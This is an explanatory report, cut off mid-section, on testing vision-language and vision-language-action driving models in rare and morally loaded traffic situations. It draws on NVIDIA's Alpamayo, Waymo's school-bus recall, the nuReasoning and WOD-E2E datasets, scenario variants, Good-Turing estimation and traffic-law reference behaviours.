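# Multimodal language models in vehicles: judging how they handle unseen and morally loaded traffic situations

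## Morally loaded driving situations and the models that meet them

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes in pictures as well as text and answers in text. Since 2023, researchers and carmakers have been adapting such models to driving. The model receives images from the vehicle's cameras, describes the scene in words, and then recommends or plans a manoeuvre. A vision-language model outputs only text, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs driving actions or a path for the vehicle to follow.

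Interest in using language models for driving comes from a weakness in earlier systems, whose history Jiang, Huang and colleagues trace in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. The first self-driving software used separate, hand-designed parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. It became reliable in ordinary conditions but remained prone to failure in unusual ones. Later "end-to-end" networks learned from recorded driving to turn sensor data directly into steering, and they also did badly with events that were rare in the recordings. Language models were first used to explain a scene while a conventional controller drove, and only later to plan. Their developers hope that a model with broad knowledge of the world will cope with situations that driving data don't cover. Whoever has to approve a particular vehicle must decide whether its model does,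 including in situations where driving well also means treating other people properly.

### Rare, unseen and morally loaded

A rare situation seldom occurs in driving logs, and engineers call the set of all such situations the long tail. An unseen, or out-of-distribution, situation differs in a relevant way from everything in the model's training data. Situations are often both rare and unseen, but they can be one without the other. A company with a million cars on the road may have trained its model on hundreds of recordings of a mattress on a motorway, which most drivers never meet. A road sign that everyone in one country passes daily is unseen for a model trained on data from another country. Growth alone keeps producing new cases. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how the robotaxis of Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's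 parent, kept running into situations they were not prepared for as the service spread to 15 US cities.

A situation is morally loaded, however common or rare it is, if the right manoeuvre depends on weighing people's safety, rights or interests, or on whether to set aside a traffic rule. A tree lying across an empty road is rare, but there is almost nothing to weigh because the car can stop and find another way. Yielding to a pedestrian who is still on the crossing when the light changes is an everyday event in any city, and each time the driver weighs the convenience of the people in the car against the safety of someone outside it.

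For a tester, success in one kind of situation is therefore weak evidence about another. A car that steers round debris unlike anything in its training data has shown that its perception and planning can generalize, but not that it will give a slow pedestrian enough time to cross. A clean record at marked crossings, which are common in training data, is also poor evidence of how the car will respond to a pedestrian who steps into the road to get round a burst water main.

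Many of these difficulties arise in one ordinary situation. A car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where a double solid line forbids passing. The oncoming lane looks empty. The car can stay behind for as long as it takes, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line to give the cyclist plenty of room.

Nothing in this situation is rare. Staying behind the cyclist obeys the rule against crossing the line but delays everyone in the queue. Squeezing past also keeps the car on its side of the line, but it is probably the worst choice for the cyclist. Crossing the line breaks the rule but protects the cyclist better, provided that the oncoming lane is empty, which the cameras may not be able to establish. An ambulance waiting behind the car, or a bend fifty metres ahead, would change how these options compare.

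### From camera images to a trajectory

NVIDIA, the US chipmaker, describes a vision-language-action model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) closely enough that one can follow the cyclist scene through it.

The model takes in video and a record of the car's recent motion, and it can also take text, such as a navigation instruction. By default, it uses four frames from each of four cameras, covering the last 0.4 seconds, according to a fact sheet that NVIDIA updated in August 2026. A vision encoder cuts each image into small square patches and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model processes (a word of text is one token or a few). An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so sixteen such images make 2,560.

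That number matters because every token takes computing time. *Alpamayo-R1* includes an alternative encoder that merges all the camera views of one moment into 288 tokens, however many cameras there are, and NVIDIA reports no major loss on its driving measures. But such averages would hardly change if the encoder lost one small detail, such as a cyclist's outstretched arm.

The tokens then go into the backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, which generates its output one token at a time. It first generates a reasoning trace, a text that describes the scene, the planned action and the reason for it. For the cyclist, the trace might be "stay behind the cyclist because the double solid line forbids passing". NVIDIA built its training traces around a fixed list of driving decisions, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering in each trace. Several of these decisions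 fit the scene. The car could follow the cyclist at a safe gap, accelerate to overtake, or make an "out-of-lane nudge", which NVIDIA defines as a brief, intentional crossing of a lane line to gain clearance around a blockage or hazard. The list therefore includes the manoeuvre that the double line forbids, and the model needs to have learned when to use it.

The model then produces a trajectory, the vehicle's planned path and speeds over the next 6.4 seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. A separate component, the trajectory decoder, generates this path from the backbone's internal state. It starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps until they form a plausible plan. Because the starting numbers differ each time, the same scene can yield different plans, such as staying behind the cyclist or going round.

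The decoder does not work directly with positions. For each time step *i* it produces an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* (how sharply the path bends), and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into speed *v*, heading *θ* and position *x*, with Δ*T* = 0.1 seconds:

*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ Δ*T*

*θ*ᵢ₊₁ = *θ*ᵢ + *κ*ᵢ *v*ᵢ Δ*T* + ½ *κ*ᵢ *a*ᵢ Δ*T*²

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ + ½ Δ*T* (*v*ᵢ cos *θ*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ₊₁ cos *θ*ᵢ₊₁)

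The sideways position *y* follows the same rule as *x*, with sines in place of cosines. Suppose the car is driving straight ahead behind the cyclist at 5 metres per second and the decoder outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 5.1 metres per second and has travelled 0.505 metres. The full plan consists of 64 such steps. This method keeps the path smooth and drivable, since a car described this way cannot move directly sideways, but it does not ensure that the path is lawful or leaves the cyclist enough room.

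Finally, low-level controllers follow the path while the model plans again from new images. NVIDIA ran the system in a test car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to get from input to plan.

NVIDIA describes the whole computation as one sequence (images, motion history, reasoning, trajectory) in which each part depends on all the earlier ones. The reasoning trace therefore comes before the trajectory and can influence it. But the decoder also has access to the images, so the design alone does not ensure that the car follows the trace.

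### Driver, adviser or teacher

Alpamayo-R1 drove that test car directly, with one model taking in the images and producing the path. An earlier example is Waymo's EMMA (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *EMMA*), which was built on a model like Google's Gemini and maps raw camera data directly to trajectories, detected objects and road layout. This design is attractive because the language model's knowledge is in the same network that picks the manoeuvre.

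Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a newsletter article based partly on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, explains that models which reason token by token can take a long and unpredictable time to answer. They can also misjudge where objects are, or report objects that do not exist. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres every second, so if a model takes two seconds to reason about the cyclist, the car travels about 28 metres in that time. Dolgov, whose company chose a different approach, called a single-model design "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Its rivals Tesla and Wayve bet on a single model because simple designs have tended to win as data and computing power grow. Waymo's research head, Dragomir Anguelov, concedes that there is "no consensus yet".

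*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo uses a language model to inform the car's driving decisions. A fast component combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data and locates the objects around the car. Alongside it, a slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets the scene as a whole. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and generates the trajectory. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a planner that only checks for free space would drive past. The vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

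This arrangement keeps reactions fast, but good advice does not guarantee good driving. In a diagram that Waymo presented in 2026, the vision-language model passes embeddings, which are lists of numbers, to the component that plans the path. The diagram also shows readable rationales as an output. A sensible rationale about the cyclist would therefore be evidence about the vision-language model, and a tester would still have to find out how much that model influences the planner.

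In *AutoMoT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that using two systems makes the architecture burdensome. They propose a single network whose reasoning and action parts run at different rates, which makes the driver and adviser less clearly separate. Their criticisms of the alternatives call for some caution because they are promoting their own design, but Waymo reports the same delay in single models.

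The language model can also stay out of the car and serve as a teacher during training. In this process, called distillation, it labels recordings, writes out reasons or demonstrates trajectories, and a much smaller student model learns to reproduce the results. NVIDIA positions its current Alpamayo models as teachers of this kind. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It needed more than 70 gigabytes of memory in NVIDIA's seven-camera test, while the in-car computer intended for the student models has 64 gigabytes. NVIDIA also offers the large model as a critic and as an automatic labeller of a developer's own recordings.

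Distilling a large teacher model into a smaller student removes the delay, because the slow model does not run in the vehicle. However, the car then lacks any knowledge the student did not learn in training, and such gaps are most likely in unseen situations. Tests of the teacher's reasoning are therefore not tests of the car. Waymo, which distils its own large models for onboard use, writes that the smaller versions retain the larger ones' superior performance, but its post gives no figures for how much of that performance they retain in unusual scenes.

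### Why general knowledge might carry over, and where it can get lost

When a ball rolls into the street, a human driver slows down because a child may be running after it. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this standard example in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* to argue that a language model can supply knowledge that driving logs lack. The logs may contain few cases of a child following a ball, but the connection is common in the text and pictures from which language models learn. The same is true of the link between a siren and giving way. If a model can apply such links to camera images, it can anticipate a hazard that no sensor has yet detected.

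The survey goes further, arguing that the main obstacle to driverless cars is shifting from perception to reasoning. This claim is harder to accept as it stands. It rests partly on a 2020 analysis of reports from Waymo and the robotaxi company Cruise, in which failures of planning and prediction stood out, but the survey also acknowledges that perception and control remain unsolved. Waymo, with more driverless miles than almost anyone, still insists on lidar and radar. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a vision-language model by itself reacts too slowly to control a moving car and locates objects too imprecisely. Knowledge about cyclists will not correct a one-metre error in a cyclist's position.

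According to 闫 (2026), in *小鹏第二代VLA大模型重大升级*, a company text from the Chinese carmaker XPeng carried by the Chinese business site Caijing, XPeng's vision-language-action model passed acceptance tests in Germany with almost no additional local training data and drove much as it does in China. If this is accurate, it suggests that the model can cope with unfamiliar roads, but XPeng gives no numbers. Coping with ordinary German traffic also doesn't show that the model can handle situations that are unusual everywhere, and it is even weaker evidence that the model can judge when a rule should give way.

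A model can know something and still fail to drive accordingly for several reasons, one of which is its training data. *Alpamayo-R1*, a paper from NVIDIA, reports that earlier datasets of driving explanations included some that advised caution without naming any action, and others that cited sunny weather or a wide road as though these explained the manoeuvre. Some relied on events later in the clip, because the labellers had watched the whole recording. In one example, the car had an instruction to turn left, but the explanation justified going straight on at a steady speed by pointing to traffic cones and a digger. A model trained on such data can learn to produce fluent explanations that have little to do with the driving.

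Adapting a general vision-language model to driving can also weaken its reasoning. Huang and colleagues examined how much driving-specific training such a model needs, and found that the training added little to scene understanding but made a large difference to producing actions. When they retrained the entire model for driving, it lost some of its capacity for complex reasoning, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Teaching a language model to drive can therefore erode the general knowledge that was the reason for using one. They address this by separating the functions inside the network so that driving training doesn't change the reasoning part. Vehicle testers should in any case test the model after this adaptation, because the general model it started from may well reason better.

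Morally loaded situations add a difficulty that more knowledge does not remove. The ball example depends on the fact that children follow balls, and once the model has that fact, nearly everyone agrees on what to do. Behind the cyclist, a model may have the relevant facts, such as what a double solid line means, how badly cyclists fare in collisions and how long the queue is, and still have no settled way to weigh them against one another. Its training text contains highway codes, but also many complaints from drivers about cyclists. General knowledge can bring the relevant considerations into view, but someone still has to decide how the car should act on them and check that it does.

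### What runs on public roads in 2026

Company announcements mix driver assistance with driverless operation, so readers need the industry's scale of automation levels to understand them. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over.

Waymo operates at Level 4 and uses a language model in an advisory role. In an August 2026 post, Waymo wrote that its Gemini-trained model supplies "hints" to the driving system in situations far outside the standard training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. A separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory. Neither this post nor the one from December 2025 gives a figure for how often a hint changes what the car does. Passengers may also use a separate Gemini assistant that talks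 to them and adjusts the air conditioning. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) states that this assistant operates entirely independently of the driving system.

XPeng is the clearest case of a company using what it calls a vision-language-action model to drive customers' cars. It began the full rollout of the second generation on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). A distilled "Lite" version runs in cars with weaker computers. In November the company placed the model in "System 1" of a new architecture, according to TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026). The term usually means the fast, intuitive part of a system.

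XPeng's other plans are at earlier stages. In August, 凤凰网科技 reported that its robotaxi has permission for tests without a safety driver at the wheel on designated roads in Guangzhou, which is still some way from a driverless service (*小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通*, 2026). XPeng expects European approval and deliveries in the first half of 2027. At the end of November, it introduced a way to run the model on the older Orin-X chips in existing cars (Sia, *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, 2026).

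The features XPeng advertised in August were a memory of the past 30 seconds, predictions of other road users' behaviour up to 6 seconds ahead, and faster responses. They did not include a written reasoning trace, so a model labelled "vision-language-action" may not state reasons that a tester can inspect. 闫 also repeats a claim that safety improved twentyfold, without explaining how XPeng measured it.

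The Mercedes-Benz CLA shows how long a product can take to follow its announcement, and how much it can differ from it. In January 2026 Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's Alpamayo would reach CLA drivers within that quarter. But when NVIDIA described the car's software, it presented a Level 2 system with an end-to-end network and a parallel conventional safety system, mentioned no language model, and expected the US launch by the end of the year. By November Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* page gave the first half of 2027 for both Germany and the United States. Mercedes-Benz developed the version already on sale in China with another company, Momenta.

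NVIDIA warns readers not to count Mercedes-Benz among the organisations named in connection with Alpamayo. Alpamayo serves as the teacher from which models for cars are distilled. When NVIDIA wrote, it expected the first production cars with these distilled models around late 2026 or early 2027. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto is on NVIDIA's list of partners for in-car computers and vehicle platforms, but this is evidence only about hardware and doesn't show whether a language model drives the cars, advises or teaches.

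Tesla and Wayve are harder to classify. Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end network, partly because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. Wayve, a start-up that trains one large model for the whole driving task, is due to supply driver assistance for a new Mercedes-Benz model, though this has only been announced so far. A journalist at Understanding AI infers from talks and diagrams that both companies' designs are close to Waymo's without the fast component that locates objects, in which case their models would do the driving. The inference rests partly on the fact that all these systems use the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. But a transformer can learn to steer from driving video without learning any language, and the argument from general knowledge does not apply to a model trained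 that way.

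## Choosing the situations to test

Testing how a driving model handles rare and morally loaded situations requires a collection of them, and every source has gaps. Driving logs contain only situations a fleet has encountered. Incident and recall reports cover only failures that somebody noticed. People who work on the road can describe scenes that no camera caught, though without exact distances or speeds. Simulators and video generators can produce almost any scene a tester thinks to ask for, but their images differ from real ones.

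*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between lacking data to train a system and lacking a reliable way to measure one, for instance because the test data are too easy, too few or already known to the model. Testers face the second problem, and solving it depends more on choosing situations carefully than on collecting many of them. The paper advises teams to record new scenes only when reusing, mining, merging or simulating data won't do, because recording is the most expensive option. It therefore makes sense to start with the logs a fleet already has.

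### Mining driving logs

Nearly all recorded driving is uneventful, and there is too much of it for people to watch, so Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, used a model to review the footage first. Their dataset, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi developer Motional, is for training and testing driving models.

The test situations were drawn from more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds, cut from logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro processed one front-camera image per second of each clip. Its instructions were, in order, to describe the scene, summarize how the car moves, list anything unusual, state whether each unusual element changed the car's behaviour, judge danger and rarity, and score the clip from 1 to 10.

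The score depends mainly on the car's behaviour. A mattress on the verge scores 3 or 4 if the car drives past it, but one in the lane scores at least 5 if the car has to slow down or go round it. Scores of 7 and 8 are for situations with elevated risk, such as those that require hard braking, and 9 and 10 are for imminent collisions and very unusual hazards.

Human experts reviewed only the clips that scored 5 or more. They confirmed 81.72% of these as valid and discarded the rest. In each valid clip, they marked the moment that required a driving decision, and the final clip runs from ten seconds before that moment to ten seconds after. The dataset has 20,000 clips.

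The 81.72% measures how often the model was right when it picked a clip. It doesn't measure how many suitable clips the model missed, because no expert looked at the clips it rejected. A tester who copies the procedure can estimate that number with little extra work by having experts review a random sample of the rejected clips. If the model rejects 75,000 clips, and experts find 20 that belong in the set among a random 1,000 of them, the model has probably missed about 1,500.

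Such misses are unlikely to be random. Gemini received one forward-facing image per second, so it could easily miss a cyclist coming up alongside or a brief hand signal. The model in the car may also miss details that another vision-language model misses, such as a pedestrian's white cane. The test set would then lack scenes in which that car is especially likely to fail, and the car's results would look better than they should. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checking cannot remove Gemini's bias.

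The behaviour rule keeps out clips that show only scenery, but it also favours situations to which the recorded car responded. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without slowing, its behaviour hasn't changed, so the clip should score lower under the instructions. A tester interested in how cars treat other people needs those clips. It would be better to ask whether the car *ought* to have changed its behaviour, although testers would then have to decide what it ought to do before selecting any clips.

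The finished set is also milder than the term "long tail" suggests. Most clips (81.3%) score 5 or 6, meaning the car had to adjust but no collision was close. Another 18.3% score 7 or 8, and only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. Huang and colleagues reserved 1,000 clips as a private test set with the same mix of difficulty, so it should contain about four of the most extreme clips, which is too few to conclude much about extreme situations.

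Work zones make up a large share of the set because they are common in Motional's logs and come in many layouts. An average over all the clips therefore depends heavily on how well a model handles work zones, so a tester should report results for each kind of situation separately.

In *WOD-E2E*, the paper on Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured rarity by mileage. They used hand-written rules and a multimodal language model together to sort driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. To test how selective this method was, they applied it to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. It picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total.

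That figure covers everything that survived the filters, not any single event such as a flock of birds on the road. It also depends on the filters, and stricter reviewers would have arrived at a smaller number. The rules use labels that Waymo's own detection and tracking software produces, so an object the software overlooked cannot trigger them. A category of hand-picked scenes may catch a few of these overlooked objects.

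Xu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100, and WOD-E2E scored much higher than the others. The mileage share is a more objective measure because it is a count rather than a model's estimate of what is unusual.

Neither dataset selects scenes for moral weight. Some morally loaded scenes appear under headings such as pedestrians or emergency vehicles, but filtering for rarity tends to exclude everyday ones, such as a slow pedestrian still on the crossing when the light changes. A tester has to find those elsewhere.

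### From an incident to a test

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Texas and Georgia repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers in both states must normally stop while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding sign on its side.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the stop arm was still out. The cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend, and as a result some stopped cars calculated that they were blocking the bus and moved out of its way. Waymo's explanation does not involve a language model, but a language model could make the same mistake of ranking one considerate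 action, getting out of the bus's way, above another, staying stopped for it.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which received the fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The filing gives testers a scene, a wrong manoeuvre and a trigger. The obvious test is to have the car stop for a bus that appears to be trying to get past. The car passes the test if it stays still until the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is folded.

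That test would have been too narrow. Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these encounters, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) quotes the district's transport director as saying that "another two or three violations" followed.

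The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case in detail. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for an oncoming school bus. Four other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to these preliminary findings, the failure began with a person's wrong answer, a cause the recall filing had not mentioned. A good test therefore keeps the required outcome fixed and varies what might prevent it, including bad advice from a human.

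By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. News reports in November 2026 still gave 19 for Austin, but that number was a year old. Topka (2025) had already cited it in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to Waymo.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's November 2025 fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin count up to January does not support this, so NHTSA is presumably including later incidents or other cities. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools close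 for the summer, and the first known incident, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. The fix did not end the violations, and it is unclear whether Waymo has ended them since.

Other reports can be used in the same way. One NHTSA recall notice (2026) concerns Waymo software that may slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and another concerns cars that enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, which a careful driver would have taken as reasons to slow down.

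Incident reports miss violations that nobody looks for. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an officer explained that bus drivers had not told the district's police about the Waymo cars. The police found the violations by reviewing footage from bus cameras after news of a similar case in Atlanta. Most encounters on the road have no such camera, and a car that edges towards an elderly pedestrian to hurry her along causes no injury that would prompt a report.

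### Interviews, simulation and generated video

For behaviour of that kind, a tester can ask the people it affects. Crossing guards, wheelchair users, delivery riders and ambulance crews all see drivers misjudge situations that are never recorded in a database. A question about a particular occasion, such as "When did a driver last make you step back?", works better than a general one like "What worries you about cars?" because it leads people to describe an event rather than give an opinion. The tester still has to supply the speeds and distances, and should check with the witness that the reconstruction is fair. Because people describe the mistakes that human drivers make, interviews will probably miss other kinds of failure, such as a car that stops correctly, asks for help and then obeys a wrong answer.

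A simulator can expose mistakes peculiar to one model. In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) let their vision-language-action model drive in simulated traffic reconstructed from recorded movements. Whenever the model got stuck or crashed, they replayed the scene to a human driver in a virtual-reality headset, who took over when it became dangerous. Each takeover marks a situation this model cannot handle. But the search starts from deadlocks and collisions, so it will miss a car that intimidates a cyclist without touching him. Fang and colleagues then trained the model on the takeovers, which makes sense for a developer, but a tester has to keep some of them back, because a scene the model has trained on can no longer show how it handles new ones.

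Generative models can now turn a written description into realistic camera footage, including scenes too dangerous to stage. The footage may contain errors, such as a child who vanishes behind a van and never reappears, or a car whose appearance is inconsistent between cameras. If the tested model then drives badly, these errors may be the cause. Testers can first generate copies of ordinary recorded scenes and compare the model's driving on the copies and the originals. Any difference indicates how much the artificial images affect its driving. Because the generator learned from existing footage, its output is probably least reliable for the unusual events that testers most want.

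### One scene, a family of tests

A single scene can show that a car stopped for a bus, but not why. It may have responded to the flashing lights, the children, or just a large yellow object. To find out which, a tester changes one fact in the scene at a time.

The January scene in Austin is a good starting point. The bus has stopped on a road without a central barrier, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the tested car is approaching from the opposite direction.

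| Fact changed | New version | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Lights off, stop arms folded | Whether the car responds to the signals or to any stationary bus |
| Road | A raised barrier between car and bus | Whether it knows that many US states then let oncoming traffic continue |
| Children | A child steps off the kerb | Whether a person in danger matters beyond the rule |
| Other drivers | Three cars drive past the bus | Whether it copies other people's violations |
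| Urgency | An ambulance with its siren on waits behind | How it weighs a patient's need against the children's safety |
| Make of bus | Same signals, different manufacturer | Whether a morally irrelevant change alters the decision |

The original and its six variants make seven tests. These can miss failures that appear only when two facts change together. For example, a car might resist pressure from other drivers' violations alone and from an ambulance alone, but give in when it faces both. Adding every pair of changes brings the total to 22, and testing every possible combination would bring it to 64. A tester with limited time might run the 22 tests first and save combinations of three or more changes for systems that pass.

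Changing only one fact is harder than it looks in the table. Replacing an adult at the kerb with a child also makes the figure smaller, so the cameras may detect it later. If the car brakes late for the child, the model could be giving too little weight to children's safety, or the cameras may not have detected this child in time. Another test with a short adult in the same spot helps to distinguish between these explanations.

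### Estimating what is still missing

No matter how long the list of situations grows, the next unusual event may be of a kind not on it. The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance of meeting a new kind from the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 unusual events, and 60 kinds of event appear only once among them. With *N* for the number of events and *N*₁ for the number of kinds seen once, the estimate is

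*P*(next event is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N* = 60 / 1,000 = 6%.

This works because an event picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the last one. If it had come last, it would have been new only when no other event of its kind was on the list, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 events, or 6%. That figure is approximate. If another 30 kinds appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 4% to 8%.

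The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. A mattress, a sofa and a ladder on the road may each add to *N*₁ if the tester lists them as separate kinds, but they add nothing if they all count as "debris". If broader headings reduce the number of kinds seen once from 60 to five, the estimate falls to 0.5%, although the roads have not changed. A tester who treats every event as unique gets an estimate of 100%. The categories in nuReasoning and WOD-E2E cannot be used here, because both lists include one for "other", so no event could ever count as new.

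A sensible definition groups situations by what the driver has to do and why. A mattress and a sofa in the road usually call for the same manoeuvre, so they can share a heading. A police officer waving traffic on looks much like one holding it back, but the two need separate headings. The tester should write down the definitions before counting and have a second person apply them independently, because anyone who can adjust the headings afterwards can get almost any count.

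The estimate is also valid only if the next event comes from the same mixture as the previous thousand. If the fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with trams and snow, the 6% no longer applies. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, so a fallen sofa and a child in the road would count equally as new kinds of event.

### Proving that a situation is unseen

A kind of event that is new to the fleet may still appear in the model's training data. Developers often start from a vision-language model that another company trained on text, images and video from the web, and that company may not disclose what it used. The web contains years of dashcam clips, including crashes, floods and animals on motorways. To show that a situation is unseen, a tester would have to establish that the training data contains nothing relevantly similar, which is impossible without access to the data.

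The usual safeguards do not establish that a situation is unlike those in the model's training data. nuReasoning keeps its 1,000 test clips private, which guards against memorization of those clips, but the model may have learned from thousands of similar ones. WOD-E2E includes some cities only in its test portion. Those cities are new to a model trained only on the training portion, but may not be new to one already trained on street scenes from around the world. Scenes recorded after the model's training ended are safer, though a recent event can still resemble many older ones. Asking the model whether it recognizes a scene provides little evidence, because models can learn from examples they cannot recall.

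Once a situation has been written about, it is a weaker test of how a model handles unseen cases. Articles about Waymo's cars and school buses now describe the scene, the mistake and the correct response in plain language. A model built in 2027 may have been trained on dozens of them, so if it stops for the bus, the response could come from general understanding or from a remembered answer.

A tester can reduce the doubt by building unusual combinations of familiar things, such as a school bus that has broken down on a tram crossing with its stop arm out while a police officer waves traffic past. The web data may well contain each element but are unlikely to contain the exact combination. The tester can also ask the developer for permission to search the driving data, which the developer holds and which are usually much smaller than the web data. If the search finds no match and the situation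 was recorded or constructed after the model's training ended, the tester can report both facts. This claim is narrower than "unseen", but other people can check it.

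## Deciding what the vehicle ought to do

A situation becomes a test only once it has a reference behaviour, which is the manoeuvre or set of acceptable manoeuvres that testers judge the car's choice against. The reference is easy to choose for the stopped school bus, because state law requires drivers to wait and almost nobody thinks the law is wrong. It is harder to choose for the cyclist on the road with the double line. If testers write down what they would do themselves, they measure whether the car agrees with them.

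Five sources offer a firmer basis for deciding what the vehicle ought to do: traffic law, the reasons experts give, public opinion, a calculation of who bears what risk, and guidance from official ethics bodies. These sources can support different manoeuvres in the same situation.

### Traffic law and the duty of care

Legislatures and courts have been refining traffic law for more than a century, and every road user is supposed to know it. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) uses that law as the basis for a complete reference on what a vehicle ought to do. It treats driving as a social contract in which all road users owe each other a duty of care, meaning reasonable effort to avoid harming one another.

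The contract covers court rulings, jury instructions and the necessity defence as well as the traffic code. The necessity defence excuses a person who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. Florida allows it only if the danger was real and imminent, the driver had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. A Texas appeals court has held that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane slightly to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

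D'Amato and colleagues derive a short hierarchy from this material. The car has a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would prevent it, obeying the rule would do more harm, and nobody else would be endangered. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules, including speed limits that most human drivers exceed. Where a rule calls for judgement, with words like "practicable" or "when safe to do so", the car should choose what keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

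Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double line, too close for the car to stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it then hits the pedestrian, without comparing the injuries that the two possible collisions could cause.

That refusal is the hardest part to accept. A swerve might dent an oncoming lorry and save the pedestrian's life, yet the hierarchy rules it out because it counts any collision as harm, however minor. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), co-author Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, replies that nobody can predict the outcome of a crash well enough to make such trades, and that people who obey the rules should not be drawn into someone else's emergency. Better prediction will weaken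 the first argument but not the second.

Strict obedience can also cause a more everyday problem by holding up traffic. D'Amato and colleagues concede this and advise developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with the regulator. Their reason is accountability, since if cars follow the traffic code, changing the code changes how they drive. Britain uses a broader legal standard, that of a careful and competent human driver, which leaves more to judgement.

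### The reasons experts give

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked specialists about the cyclist problem. They start from "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. On this view, a machine is under control if its behaviour follows the reasons of the people concerned, so someone has to find out what those reasons are.

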